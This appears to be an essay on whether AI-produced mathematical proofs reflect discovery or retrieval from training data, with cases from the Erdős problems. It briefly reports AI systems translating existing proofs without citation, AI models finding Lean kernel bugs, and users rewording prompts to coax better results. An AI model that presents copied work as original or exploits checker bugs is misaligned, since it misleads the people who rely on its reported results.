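# Whether AI mathematical results show discovery beyond training data

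## How the systems are built and what their training data contains

By late 2026, artificial intelligence systems had settled many open mathematical problems, some of them famous. Computer programs have checked many of the proofs line by line, so few mathematicians dispute that those proofs are correct. But the systems learn from a vast body of text, a good part of it mathematics that people wrote, so a correct proof may be a discovery, a copy, or something in between.

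In January 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several of the questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. One of them, number 397 in Thomas Bloom's online database of Erdős problems, already had an answer. Liu (2026) recounts in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that it was the third question on a 2012 exam used to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students.

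In October OpenAI released a machine-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is to solve certain optimization problems even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for years, read it that night and said it used a "completely new bizarre code", a way of encoding information that was neither the "long code" nor the "short code" of earlier work. Her messages appear in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), a blog post by her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. They are one reader's first impressions, and she also complained that the paper was close to unreadable. But she would be among the people most likely to recognise the code if something obviously similar had appeared in earlier work.

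### Language models

A language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by picking a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. The probabilities depend on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters.

Pretraining sets the model's parameters from existing text. For a document with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the training procedure adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce the sum $-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$, which shrinks when the model gives a higher probability to the token that came next. After training on many documents, the model retains the text only through its parameters, which make some continuations likely and others unlikely. It can often reproduce a passage that occurred many times almost word for word, while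 a passage that occurred once may leave only a slight tendency, such as trying a certain lemma when a certain hypothesis appears. The model therefore has no sharp internal division between reproducing a particular proof and following the usual pattern of such proofs.

In reinforcement learning, which usually follows, the model writes many attempts at a problem, a scoring rule gives each attempt $y$ a reward $R(y)$, and training makes the better attempts more probable. In a simple version, training moves the parameters $\theta$ in the direction $(R(y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)$, where $b$ is the average reward, so attempts that score above average become more likely and those that score below average become less likely. In mathematics, the reward can simply be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else.

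During reinforcement learning, the model learns from text it generated itself, so no person needs to have written the successful attempt. But this training can only strengthen what the model already produces occasionally. If a thousand attempts at a problem all fail, every reward equals the average and the parameters don't change. How far reinforcement learning can move a model away from its pretraining therefore depends heavily on having problems that the model solves sometimes but not always.

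### Proof assistants and what Lean checks

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof is one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. The check involves so many steps that it is done by software called a proof assistant. Lean, which is also a programming language, is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026).

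Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as a program of that type. For example, a proof that "A and B" implies "B and A" is a function that takes a proof of A paired with a proof of B and returns the pair in reverse order. A small trusted program, the kernel, works out the function's type and compares it with the statement. People rarely write long proofs at this level and instead use tactics, helper programs that carry out a step such as an induction and generate the underlying code. A faulty tactic does no harm as long as the kernel rejects its output. Beyond its logical rules, Lean has three standard axioms: a form of the axiom of choice, a rule that equivalent propositions are equal, and a rule about treating related objects as one. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, permits only these axioms in its test of AI systems on open problems.

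The kernel checks a proof against the formal statement someone typed, which may contain mistakes. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. The code looks right and compiles, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. The kernel would reject any attempted proof of it, but a different mistake could turn a hard conjecture into an easy one. A formal file may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. Of the roughly 290 OpenAI papers from October 2026 that came with Lean code, Xena counts around 38 whose code does not state the main theorem.

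The same post lists four questions to ask of any AI-written Lean proof, and the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows what it takes to answer them all. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the points where a function closely tied to the prime numbers equals zero. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the proof was checked. The formal statement was already in Lean's main library, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines of code and got the same result. Two independent tools compared the theorem at the end of the code with the library's statement and found them identical. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the exported proof. Using several helps guard against bugs in any one of them. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a spike in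 bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026, as AI models became good at finding them, though he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit one unless somebody had asked it to. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

A proof assistant's kernel accepts a proof copied from a textbook as readily as one that nobody had thought of. As Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *From Solvers to Research*, acceptance by a kernel does not establish that a result is new or that it matters.

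### Proposing and checking

Most of the systems pair a component that proposes with a component that checks. In the proof assistant Lean, this can happen one step at a time. The language model receives a text record of what remains to be proved and which assumptions are available, then suggests a tactic, and Lean returns either an updated record or an error message. The model then suggests another tactic, or the system returns to an earlier step and tries a different branch. Stronger models can write a whole proof and revise it using the error messages. The checker can also be a short program. If the task is to find a large set of points with some property, the program can test the property and count the points.

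The proposer can be wrong nearly all the time because a strict checker rejects false proofs, but it still has to find the true ones. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models the same 68 open Erdős problems, with the same tools, final checker and budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored zero.

Liu argues that many of the earlier systems still relied partly on brute force. They searched a narrow space that their designers had fixed in advance and checked every candidate automatically, while the model pruned the search. Liu grants that this pruning is a form of intuition and that the boundary between clever search and intelligence is debatable. That seems right, and it is a reason to check how wide the search space was before deciding how much credit the model deserves.

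Some newer systems work in ordinary mathematical English and use a second language model to check the work. The loop looks the same, but it no longer guarantees correctness, because the second model learned its standards from training and can miss a mistake. Liu describes a comparison involving a program in which one agent suggests possible errors and another tests those suggestions. The program found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had missed in each of eleven OpenAI preprints.

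The checker can also be used during training. If reinforcement learning rewards the model for proofs that Lean accepts, every accepted proof changes the model's parameters, so the checker in effect adds to what the model learns from.

### The layers of training data

Training data here means everything a model's parameters were fitted to, and human data means the part that people wrote or judged. The distinction matters because a result can lie outside human data and still depend heavily on machine-generated examples.

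The largest part of the training data is ordinary text: papers, textbooks, lecture notes, forum answers and computer code. Some models get extra training in mathematics. Jiang and colleagues mention Llemma, which continued its pretraining on mathematical papers, web pages and code, and DeepSeekMath, which was trained on a large amount of mathematical web data. Such a collection could easily include a 2012 exam paper that nobody added deliberately.

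Formal libraries make up a much smaller but clean part of the training data. Mathlib, the main library for Lean, has over two million lines of curated code and covers most of undergraduate mathematics and a substantial part of graduate study, by Taylor's account. It counts as human data even though a machine has checked it, because people chose the definitions and shaped the proofs. Formal mathematics in general may not count as human data for much longer. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis alone is about eight times as long as Mathlib, and a future model trained on whatever Lean code is public could have more machine-written proofs than human-written ones in its training data.

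Training also uses human judgments. Raters compare or grade answers, and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. A rating contains much less mathematical information than a paper, but a rater who marks one approach as promising does convey some.

Machines also produce some of the training problems. AlphaGeometry's language model learned from geometry theorems and proofs generated by a symbolic deduction engine. These theorems had no human author, but they still depended on rules and definitions that people chose. AlphaProof searched for its own proofs and used Lean to check them, but most of the statements it practiced on were machine translations of problems written by people.

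Training data may also include conversations with users. Mathematicians now discuss unfinished work with chatbots, and whether those conversations are used for training depends on each company's terms and the user's settings. An idea could therefore be in the training data without having been published.

Text that a model reads while it works can supply an answer just as well as its training data can. Many systems search the web, but Adamczewski and Bloom cut off network access and supplied an offline copy of 476,000 pure-mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

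### Why absence is hard to show

A single document containing a solution is enough to show that the solution was available to a model, but ruling this out would require searching all of the model's training data. The companies behind the leading commercial models do not publish that data, so outsiders search the public literature instead and hope that it is a fair substitute.

Even with a full copy of the training data, it would be hard to tell whether a result was already in it. A text search finds matching words, but a theorem can appear in other notation, under another name, or as a lemma in a paper on something else. A Chinese exam paper, for example, could include an Erdős problem without mentioning Erdős. Contamination, the presence of a test problem or its solution in the training data, therefore has to include every possible wording, and a failed search does not rule it out.

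Adamczewski and Bloom, drawing on a remark by the mathematician Terence Tao, describe a spectrum from solutions already in the literature to solutions that apply or recombine known techniques in a way that would count as legitimate research. They chose open problems so that a model could have no complete solution to reproduce. This safeguard fails if a problem labelled open has already been solved, as number 397 had been. A forgotten solution is less likely for the problems on their list, most of which have had a great deal of attention. But they concede that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small change to an existing method, and that experts can take time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one.

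Erdős problem 281 is hard to place on that spectrum because a model can learn from a proof without copying it. Earlier proofs may have influenced GPT-5.2 Pro's answer, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, but Tao found the model's proof "rather different" from them.

Even when the decisive idea is missing from the training data, it may have come from the user rather than the model. Users are often skilled mathematicians, and companies and researchers seldom publish the full exchange that led to a result.

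### From FunSearch to the Riemann hypothesis

Google DeepMind published FunSearch in December 2023 and AlphaGeometry in January 2024, and in July 2024 AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The first cluster of AI results on Erdős problems came in January 2026, and in February AI systems attempted First Proof, a set of ten unpublished research problems. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. On 19 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had stood since 1939 (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*). Results in August included OpenAI's work on ten open problems, a Hadamard matrix of order 668, and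 a theorem from Anthropic about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. In September OpenAI announced a proof, covered by Scientific American, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations with an external force can blow up. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, including the Unique Games proof. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had obtained with Anthropic's models. Aaronson writes about the release in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

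## What it can mean for a result to go beyond the training data

Most of the results in that chronology were new in the sense that nobody had published them, but that does not establish how much they differ from what the systems had learned. A theorem can be missing from the literature because nobody bothered to write it out, or because it depends on an object nobody had thought to define. Proving the second kind of theorem is a very different achievement from proving the first.

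### Five grades

It helps to sort results into five grades by how the system reached them: retrieval, application of a known method to a new instance, scored search, recombination and new construction. The grades don't measure importance, so a retrieved theorem can matter more to a working mathematician than a new construction.

Retrieval means returning a result that already exists in writing, whether from memory or by searching, with or without naming the source. Showing retrieval requires an earlier document with the same result, but that is not enough, because the system may have worked the result out independently. Shared details, such as odd notation or an unnecessary detour, are better evidence of copying. A record of the system's reasoning also helps. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, searched the reasoning logs of Aletheia,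 a Google DeepMind research agent, after finding that three of its solutions were already in the literature. Based on the logs, Aletheia did not appear to have taken the answers directly from those papers, but the model could still have absorbed them during pretraining, a danger the team calls "subconscious plagiarism". A result that the system rediscovered independently belongs in one of the other grades, depending on the method used, even though the result is old.

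A system solves a new instance by a known method when it settles a statement nobody had settled, using a procedure someone had already written down. For example, the textbook proof that $\sqrt{2}$ is irrational also works for the square root of the prime 1,000,003, a case that quite possibly nobody has written out. The evidence for this grade is that an expert can name the method and apply it to the new input without making any real choices. If the method needs changes, the grade depends on whether they are routine, and experts will sometimes disagree about that.

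In scored search, a system proposes many candidate objects or programs and keeps those that an automatic scorer rates best. The winning object may not appear in anything people have written, and comparing it with published results shows whether it improves on them. One also needs to know who wrote the scorer, what form the candidates could take and how many the system tried. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) ranks systems by how much of this setup they control. Systems on the lower levels search with concepts and success criteria that people supplied, while a system on the highest level would change those concepts and criteria. The paper places most headline results on the lower levels, but it dates from July 2026, before the October and November proofs.

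Recombination means reaching a new result by combining known methods. Establishing it requires tracing each method to an earlier source, then searching for a source that already combines them and finding none. The tracing can be conclusive, but the search depends on how well the searchers know the literature, and specialists in one method may not read the journals where someone combined it with another.

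A new construction is an object, definition or method that experts do not find in earlier work, even in parts. At first, the only evidence that it is new is that specialists do not recognise it. Dana Moshkovitz's reaction to the code in the Unique Games proof is an example. The evidence gets stronger as more people check, especially people from neighbouring fields, but a single old paper can show that the construction is not new. For this reason, Feng and colleagues describe their classification as at best an upper bound on novelty.

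Companies often withhold the facts needed to choose between these grades. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) lists four: the number of attempts, the amount of human scaffolding, the amount of computing used, and the extent of contamination from earlier literature. A very large number of attempts would suggest that the system relied more on search than is apparent from the finished proof.

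### Boden's distinctions

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2004) separates psychological creativity, which produces a surprising and valuable idea that is new to the person who has it, from historical creativity, which produces one that, as far as anyone knows, no one has had before. Her example is a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Boden would call the girl imaginative even though Shakespeare had the idea first, unless an adult had brought some of the key ideas into the conversation. A chatbot's result raises the same doubt when a skilled mathematician has prompted it at length.

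While companies keep their training data private, it is hard to establish that a result was new to a commercial model. It is easier to investigate whether the result was new to history. A historically new result was also new to the model, unless the idea reached the training data through private conversations. But a result can be new to the model without being historically new, because the model may never have seen an obscure paper that contains it.

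Boden also distinguishes three ways in which new ideas arise. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Exploratory creativity works inside an accepted style of thinking, which she compares to driving down a small road that was already on the map. Transformational creativity changes the style of thinking itself. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) illustrates this with the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé. Under the rule that all organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms, benzene could not be a ring. Kekulé had to change that rule before anyone could explore the chemistry that the change made possible.

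Recombination corresponds fairly closely to combinational creativity. Solving a new instance by a known method is exploratory, and so is most scored search, where the rules of the space are written into the program. New construction overlaps with transformational creativity but is broader, because someone can build a strange new graph within ordinary graph theory without changing any of the subject's rules.

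Boden concedes that there is no sharp line between exploring and transforming, because even a trivial rule change allows something that was impossible before. Someone has to judge whether the change is superficial, and the same is true of a proof that modifies a known technique.

In 2009 Boden thought combination was the hardest of the three kinds of creativity for computers, because programs could easily generate combinations but lacked the knowledge to pick out the interesting ones. Language models now have much of that knowledge for mathematics. A checker can also reject incorrect combinations, though not correct ones that are uninteresting.

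### Hint length

Timothy Gowers suggests a way to measure how hard a result was to reach, which neither set of categories does. His suggestion appears in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (2026), by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, in which nine mathematicians discuss a proof by an OpenAI model. He calls the measure "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts", an idea that came up in his research group at Cambridge. Ordinary Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. Gowers replaces the program with hints and the computer with an expert.

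Suppose an expert who receives $k$ bits of hints can finish the proof in time $t$. The difficulty is then roughly

$$2^k + t.$$

The first term is $2^k$ because an expert without the hint could try all $2^k$ possible sequences of $k$ bits. Time is measured in units of one try. With $k = 10$ and $t = 1{,}000$, the difficulty is $1{,}024 + 1{,}000 = 2{,}024$. Each extra bit doubles the first term, so with $k = 30$ and the same $t$, the difficulty is about 1.07 billion, and the thousand units of work at the end hardly matter.

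It makes sense to use whichever hints give the smallest total. If an expert would need a million units of time without a hint, but only a thousand after a ten-bit hint, the difficulty is about two thousand.

The length of a hint depends on how it is encoded. Gowers imagines a "hint book" that assigns short codes to advice that is often useful, so that "look for a counterexample" might take a single bit. For an idea already in the literature, the expert needs either no hint or a generic instruction to look it up, so retrieval has a very short hint length. A recombination needs hints that point to the right methods, and a new construction needs a description of something not in the book. These lengths can overlap, because picking out two known methods from remote fields may take more bits than describing a modest new definition.

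Gowers points out that some short hints are very surprising. When nearly every expert believes a conjecture, a hint that it is false takes one bit to state but carries more than one bit of information. Gowers does not commit to a formula for this, but in information theory a fact to which the expert gave probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. A fact with even odds carries one bit, and one that seemed 1% likely carries about 6.6. Gowers also mentions simple proofs that took a long time to find because their ideas had "no right to work" or came from a distant area.

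His other caveat is that the formula leaves out the time needed to explore the tree of possible hints. An expert may have to follow a bad hint for a long time before giving it up. If each of the 1,024 ten-bit hints took 1,000 units to test, the search would take about a million units, not the 2,024 the formula gives. Gowers thinks one could adjust the measure for both problems. But $t$ also varies with the expert's knowledge and motivation, and he gives no figure for any actual proof, so for now hint length is more useful for comparing two proofs than for scoring one.

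### Three hard cases

If a model rewrites a published proof about matrices in the language of linear maps, the result is retrieval, even if the two texts share few words, because a term-by-term dictionary converts one proof into the other. Sometimes the copying is more direct. Porto (2026) recounts in *Beyond Correctness* that AI systems in the second round of the First Proof project solved several problems by translating an existing proof without citing it. They kept its terminology and notation line by line, so closely that a referee would have called it plagiarism in a human author.

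Translating a problem from one field of mathematics to another can itself be a discovery. If nobody knew that a certain question about graphs was equivalent to one about polynomials, finding the equivalence may be harder than applying the existing proof. Such a result is recombination, or a new construction if the translation requires objects that neither field had. If someone who knows both fields could do the conversion mechanically, the result is just a translation.

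Suppose one paper proves that A implies B, and another, in a different field, proves that B implies C. Nobody has noticed that together they show that A implies C. The missing proof is one line long and plainly a recombination, but it can still be hard to find. TheoremSearch, a search engine for mathematics, indexes 9.2 million statements, which make about 42 trillion pairs. Specifying one of those pairs takes about 45 bits of information. Experts don't search blindly, so they would need a much shorter hint to find the right pair, but the figure gives some idea of how a short argument can go unnoticed for decades.

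Human mathematics has cases of roughly this kind. Daniel Litt, writing in the same collection as Gowers, mentions the finite field Kakeya conjecture and the sensitivity conjecture, well-known problems that Zeev Dvir and Hao Huang, respectively, solved with fairly short, clever arguments. Jacob Tsimerman warns there that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is complete. This is a good reason to distrust estimates of hint length from people who have already read the answer.

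A correct theorem may also be too trivial for anyone to have written down. A computer that multiplies two random 50-digit numbers almost certainly produces a true equation that appears in no document. This is a new instance solved by a known method, so a result's absence from the literature can mean very little. Feng and colleagues found no earlier source for some Aletheia solutions, but they think it highly plausible that people had found these solutions years before and had not considered them important enough to publish.

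### Measuring novelty automatically

AI systems can produce theorems faster than people can look them up, and researchers have started to automate the search. The simplest test counts a theorem as new if it is missing from Lean's library, Mathlib. Porto explains that this test wrongly counts as new any trivial statement that nobody put in the library and any published theorem that nobody has formalized, which includes most of research mathematics.

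A filter can remove trivial statements, but a conjecture that passes it may already be a published theorem. Porto describes an earlier program, LeanConjecturer, which generated 12,289 conjectures from 40 files. Of these, 3,776 were valid Lean statements that passed its test for non-triviality.

Porto's own system, AViD, also searches the ordinary literature. A language model first translates a paper's statements into Lean. AViD then tries six automatic tactics on each statement and marks it as trivial if any tactic proves it within its time limit of 10 or 30 seconds. In one trial, a language model told to invent an original theorem about even numbers produced one that a tactic could prove unaided. AViD searches Mathlib for the remaining statements and, if it finds nothing there, searches two indexes of papers and textbooks that together hold about 17 million statements. Another language model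 judges whether any earlier statement found this way is equivalent.

AViD can also compare two proofs of the same theorem. It lists the earlier results on which each proof relies, as sets $A$ and $B$, and computes

$$d(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Two proofs that $\sqrt{2}$ is irrational shared 5 of 18 such results, giving a distance of about 0.72. Porto also tried Euclid's and Euler's proofs that there are infinitely many primes. These use quite different ideas, but in Lean both became a call to the same library theorem. The formula therefore measures the difference between two formal files, which may not match the difference between the ideas. Porto did not get as far as applying it to real papers.

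To test the search, Porto collected papers whose authors had withdrawn them from the preprint server arXiv because someone else had already proved the result. Twelve withdrawal notes identified the earlier work. Porto looked for all twelve earlier works by name in the two indexes and found none, so better matching would not have helped. Most dated from before 1991, and one was a theorem that Hardy and Littlewood had proved around 1928. The indexes also caused false matches. Until Porto excluded each paper from its own search results, three of seven papers came up as earlier versions of themselves.

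These were small tests of an early system, but one limitation comes from its design. AViD evaluates one statement at a time, so Porto expects it to miss papers that are novel because they combine known results, and definitions that change how people see a problem. It is therefore weakest on recombination and new construction, the grades people argue about most.

In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) used a language model, Claude Fable 5.1, to examine 38 of the 372 problem families in OpenAI's October release. Claude picked out the main devices in each proof, looked for precedents and labelled the devices new, new combination, incremental or unclear. "New" meant that Claude had found no precedent for the device, even if its parts were classical. Under the stricter definition of new construction above, some of these devices would count as recombinations. For some entries, Claude relied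 on its existing knowledge and a few sources, without a fresh search. Xie still found useful evidence in the published summary of the reasoning about one set of equations from plasma physics. The summary cites a closely related earlier work six times, but the finished paper never mentions it.

The instructions for *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that assesses papers in any field, remind the language model that it has seen only a limited number of candidates, perhaps 30, and that the search was not exhaustive. Even a complete search would not show whether a result is interesting. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, programs such as TxGraffiti can generate mathematical conjectures and easily test them against a table of examples, but people still have to judge which ones are new and worth pursuing.

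### If all mathematics recombines

One can object that no result earns the top grade, because human mathematicians also only recombine existing ideas. Boden partly supports this objection, saying that the vast majority of what historically creative scientists do is exploration, and that even Crick and Watson spent most of their time exploring spaces opened by rare moments of transformation. Kekulé's ring was already a familiar shape. And every proof is made of old pieces if it is divided finely enough, since all Lean proofs use the same few logical rules.

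Whether a result is more than a recombination of known parts depends on what counts as a part. If the parts are logical rules, every proof is a recombination, and the test can't distinguish one result from another. It is more useful to treat the lemmas, definitions and techniques that a specialist would name and cite as the parts. By that standard, some human work is recombination and some is not, although the boundary will stay disputed.

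Even if AI only recombines existing ideas, its results can differ in whether they were already in print and in how many hints an expert would need to find them. Gowers expects any remaining gap between human and machine mathematicians to be one of degree rather than kind. On that view, the objection that AI "only recombines" applies to human mathematicians too, and it is more useful to ask how far apart the combined ideas were.

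It also matters what the model and the human mathematicians each had to start with. Tao observes that these systems are trained on theories that mathematicians spent centuries reworking into definitive form. The people who first developed those theories had only cruder versions to work from. A model that recombines the finished theories may therefore be doing something easier than a person who recombined the cruder ones, even if the two steps look alike on paper.

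An experiment could control what a system knows at the start. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) suggests training a language model only on mathematics up to a certain date and comparing its discoveries with what people found later. Peter Sarnak's "AlphaZero Test", which Jiang and colleagues describe, is stricter. It is named after the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. A theorem prover would have to decide the Ramanujan conjecture, a statement about the size of certain whole numbers, from its elementary statement alone, with no outside data or theory. Pierre Deligne completed the proof in 1974 using advanced methods from algebraic geometry that others had spent many years developing. A prover that passed would have had to develop equivalent methods or find another route, and it could not have taken either from human writing.

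## Finding forgotten solutions: the Erdős problems

Training a model only on texts published before a set date would establish in advance what it could have known. With the Erdős problems, people have mostly checked afterwards, searching for an older solution once someone announces a new one. They have found older solutions so often that these problems are useful for studying retrieval, as well as results that look like retrieval but may not be.

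Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, wrote more than 1,500 papers and posed thousands of questions in them and in his letters, offering cash prizes for some. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting the questions for his own use and put the list online. It grew from a couple of hundred problems to more than 1,200. By August 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, 565 were solved and 652 were open.

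### What "open" means in the database

Bloom's database lists a problem as open if he knows of no solution. The mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke write that, in practice, this means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. Their explanation appears in their chapters of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025).

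Such searches fail easily. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent some time on problem 490 and recommended it to fellow students before finding a 1976 paper that had solved it. The paper's title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", didn't indicate which problem it addressed. Feng and colleagues note that Marshall Hall published a counterexample to problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős asked the question.

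Erdős sometimes worded his problems ambiguously, and Bloom had to choose the most sensible reading for the website. A proof can therefore solve the problem as posted without answering the question Erdős intended.

### The claim of October 2025

In the autumn of 2025, Sawhney was testing ChatGPT for literature searches. He tried it on problem 339, which concerns a set $A$ of whole numbers such that every sufficiently large number is a sum of at most $r$ members of $A$. The question is whether the sums of exactly $r$ different members must make up a positive share of all whole numbers. It comes from a 100-page paper cited by roughly 700 later works, any of which might have contained the answer. Sawhney gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of the problem's web page, and it found a published solution on the first attempt.

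Scientific American reports that Sawhney then contacted Sellke, who had recently taken leave from his university to work for OpenAI. They asked GPT-5 about every problem listed as open and told it to search for a solution despite that label.

Sellke announced that the model had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, went further. In a post preserved in eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, he announced solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems that he said had all been open for decades. Other OpenAI researchers echoed the claim, according to The Decoder. Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found references he had not known about. Weil deleted the post.

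Sawhney and Sellke's November account is more careful. It lists ten problems with previously published solutions and ten more with noteworthy partial results in the literature, along with a corrected misprint in problem 1041. Only one item, problem 848, involved new mathematics. GPT-5 contributed an idea that, together with earlier suggestions from three people on Bloom's site, allowed Sawhney and Sellke to finish a proof.

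Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, was right that the model's solutions were not new, but writing that it had simply scraped answers off the internet made the search sound easier than it was. The solution to problem 515, about integrals of complex functions, was in a 1984 paper that covers a more general class of functions and mentions neither Erdős nor his problem. Problem 1043 was settled in a side comment between two theorems of a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind that comment was in an earlier paper in German.

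For a weaker form of problem 750, the model even supplied a missing step. The problem asks for a certain kind of graph (a network of points, some joined by lines) in which any $m$ points include at least $(\tfrac12-\varepsilon)m$ with no lines between them. A 1982 paper had shown something slightly different, that any $m$ points include $(1-\varepsilon)m$ that split into two groups with no lines inside either group. The larger group contains at least half of these points, so its size is at least

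$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)m}{2} = \left(\tfrac12 - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)m,$$

which is more than enough. The deduction is easy, and Sawhney and Sellke say so, but a keyword search could not have made it. It is retrieval with a very small piece of reasoning added.

### Old answers to problems 333, 397 and 1089

The October searches set out to find old papers. Over the following months, people announced new proofs and learned of the old papers later.

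In December 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, began giving batches of open problems to the newest models. They noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told that a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make each problem seem easier than it was. On Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof for problem 333, on sums of sets of integers. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely on its own. A few hours later, another user pointed to a 1977 paper by Erdős himself that had already settled the question. Barreto admitted the mistake, said it was the second time this had happened to him, and asked everyone to search the literature more thoroughly.

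Google DeepMind's Aletheia had located the 1977 solution earlier that month, but the team had not yet published its findings when people were celebrating GPT-5.2 for proving the result. The public record does not show whether GPT-5.2 had learned the 1977 argument in training.

Problem 397, the one from the 2012 Chinese selection exam, is simple enough to show in full. Write $C_m$ for the central binomial coefficient $\binom{2m}{m}$, the number of ways to choose $m$ things from $2m$. Erdős asked whether only finitely many products of different $C_m$ can equal a product of other ones. Aletheia answered no, with an infinite family of examples. For every $k \ge 3$,

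$$C_k \, C_{2k-2} \, C_{8k^2-8k+2} = C_{k-1} \, C_{2k} \, C_{8k^2-8k+1}.$$

For $k=3$, the identity is $C_3\,C_4\,C_{50} = C_2\,C_6\,C_{49}$. Since $C_{50}/C_{49} = 3.96$, dividing both sides by $C_{49}$ gives $20 \times 70 \times 3.96$ on the left and $6 \times 924$ on the right, both equal to 5,544. The general proof needs only the formula $C_x/C_{x-1} = 2(2x-1)/x$ and some cancelling.

GPT-5.2 Pro, working with Harmonic's Lean prover Aristotle, later arrived at the same counterexample. Both systems could have learned it from the exam, which people discuss on a web forum where one poster complained that the question was too easy. They could also have worked it out themselves, since the ratio formula suggests looking for consecutive numbers whose ratios cancel, and two solvers who did that might well find the same family.

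The evidence of copying is stronger for problem 1089. Let $g_d(n)$ be the smallest number of points in $d$-dimensional space that guarantees at least $n$ different distances between them. The problem is whether $g_d(n)/d^{\,n-1}$ approaches a limit as $d$ grows. It does, and for $n \ge 2$ the limit is $1/(n-1)!$. To see why, let $s = n-1$ and consider the largest set of points with at most $s$ different distances. By a published theorem, this set has at most $\binom{d+s}{s}$ points. For a lower bound, take all lists of $d+1$ zeros and ones with exactly $s$ ones. These $\binom{d+1}{s}$ points lie in a $d$-dimensional slice and have at most $s$ different distances. Both bounds grow like $d^s/s!$.

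After Aletheia gave this argument, people found that a remark in a 1981 paper by Bannai and Bannai had already answered the question. Bannai and Bannai apparently didn't know that Erdős had asked it. Aletheia's reasoning logs contain no record of Aletheia opening that paper, but they contain many mentions of its 1983 sequel, which has very similar bibliographic details. Feng and colleagues classify the result as an independent rediscovery under their rules, but concede that it is very likely a case of the "subconscious plagiarism" they warn about.

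### No earlier proof: problems 728 and 1196

Barreto and Price had more success with problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers divide others. By 4 January 2026 they had a solution from GPT-5.2 Pro. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that the website's statement of the problem was vague, and that the first proof settled a reading Erdős may not have intended. A further exchange with the model followed, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a Lean proof that matched the community's reading.

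Tao called this a milestone because AI had solved the problem more or less autonomously, after some feedback on a first attempt, and nobody knew of an earlier proof. He added that people had found similar results with similar proofs. Barreto, who also co-wrote the Aletheia study, stresses there that the solutions to 728 and two related problems, 401 and 729, closely follow earlier human arguments and seem to draw on the work of the number theorist Carl Pomerance. So although the theorem was new in January, its proof looks like a known method applied to a new instance, perhaps with some adaptation.

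Problem 1196 is a better candidate for discovery beyond training data. It concerns primitive sets, which are collections of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as 2, 5, 9 and 21. Such a set can be infinite, as the primes are, so mathematicians need a suitable measure of its size. Erdős asked how large such a set can be. Barreto and Price settled the question with AI help in a paper of May 2026, written with Tao, the primitive-set specialist Jared Duker Lichtman and others. The proof is correct, and *LeanMarathon* (2026), which describes a system for translating papers into Lean, reports two formal versions of it, each about 4,000 lines long. The May 2026 paper also covers problems 164 and 1217, so its methods were useful for more than one question.

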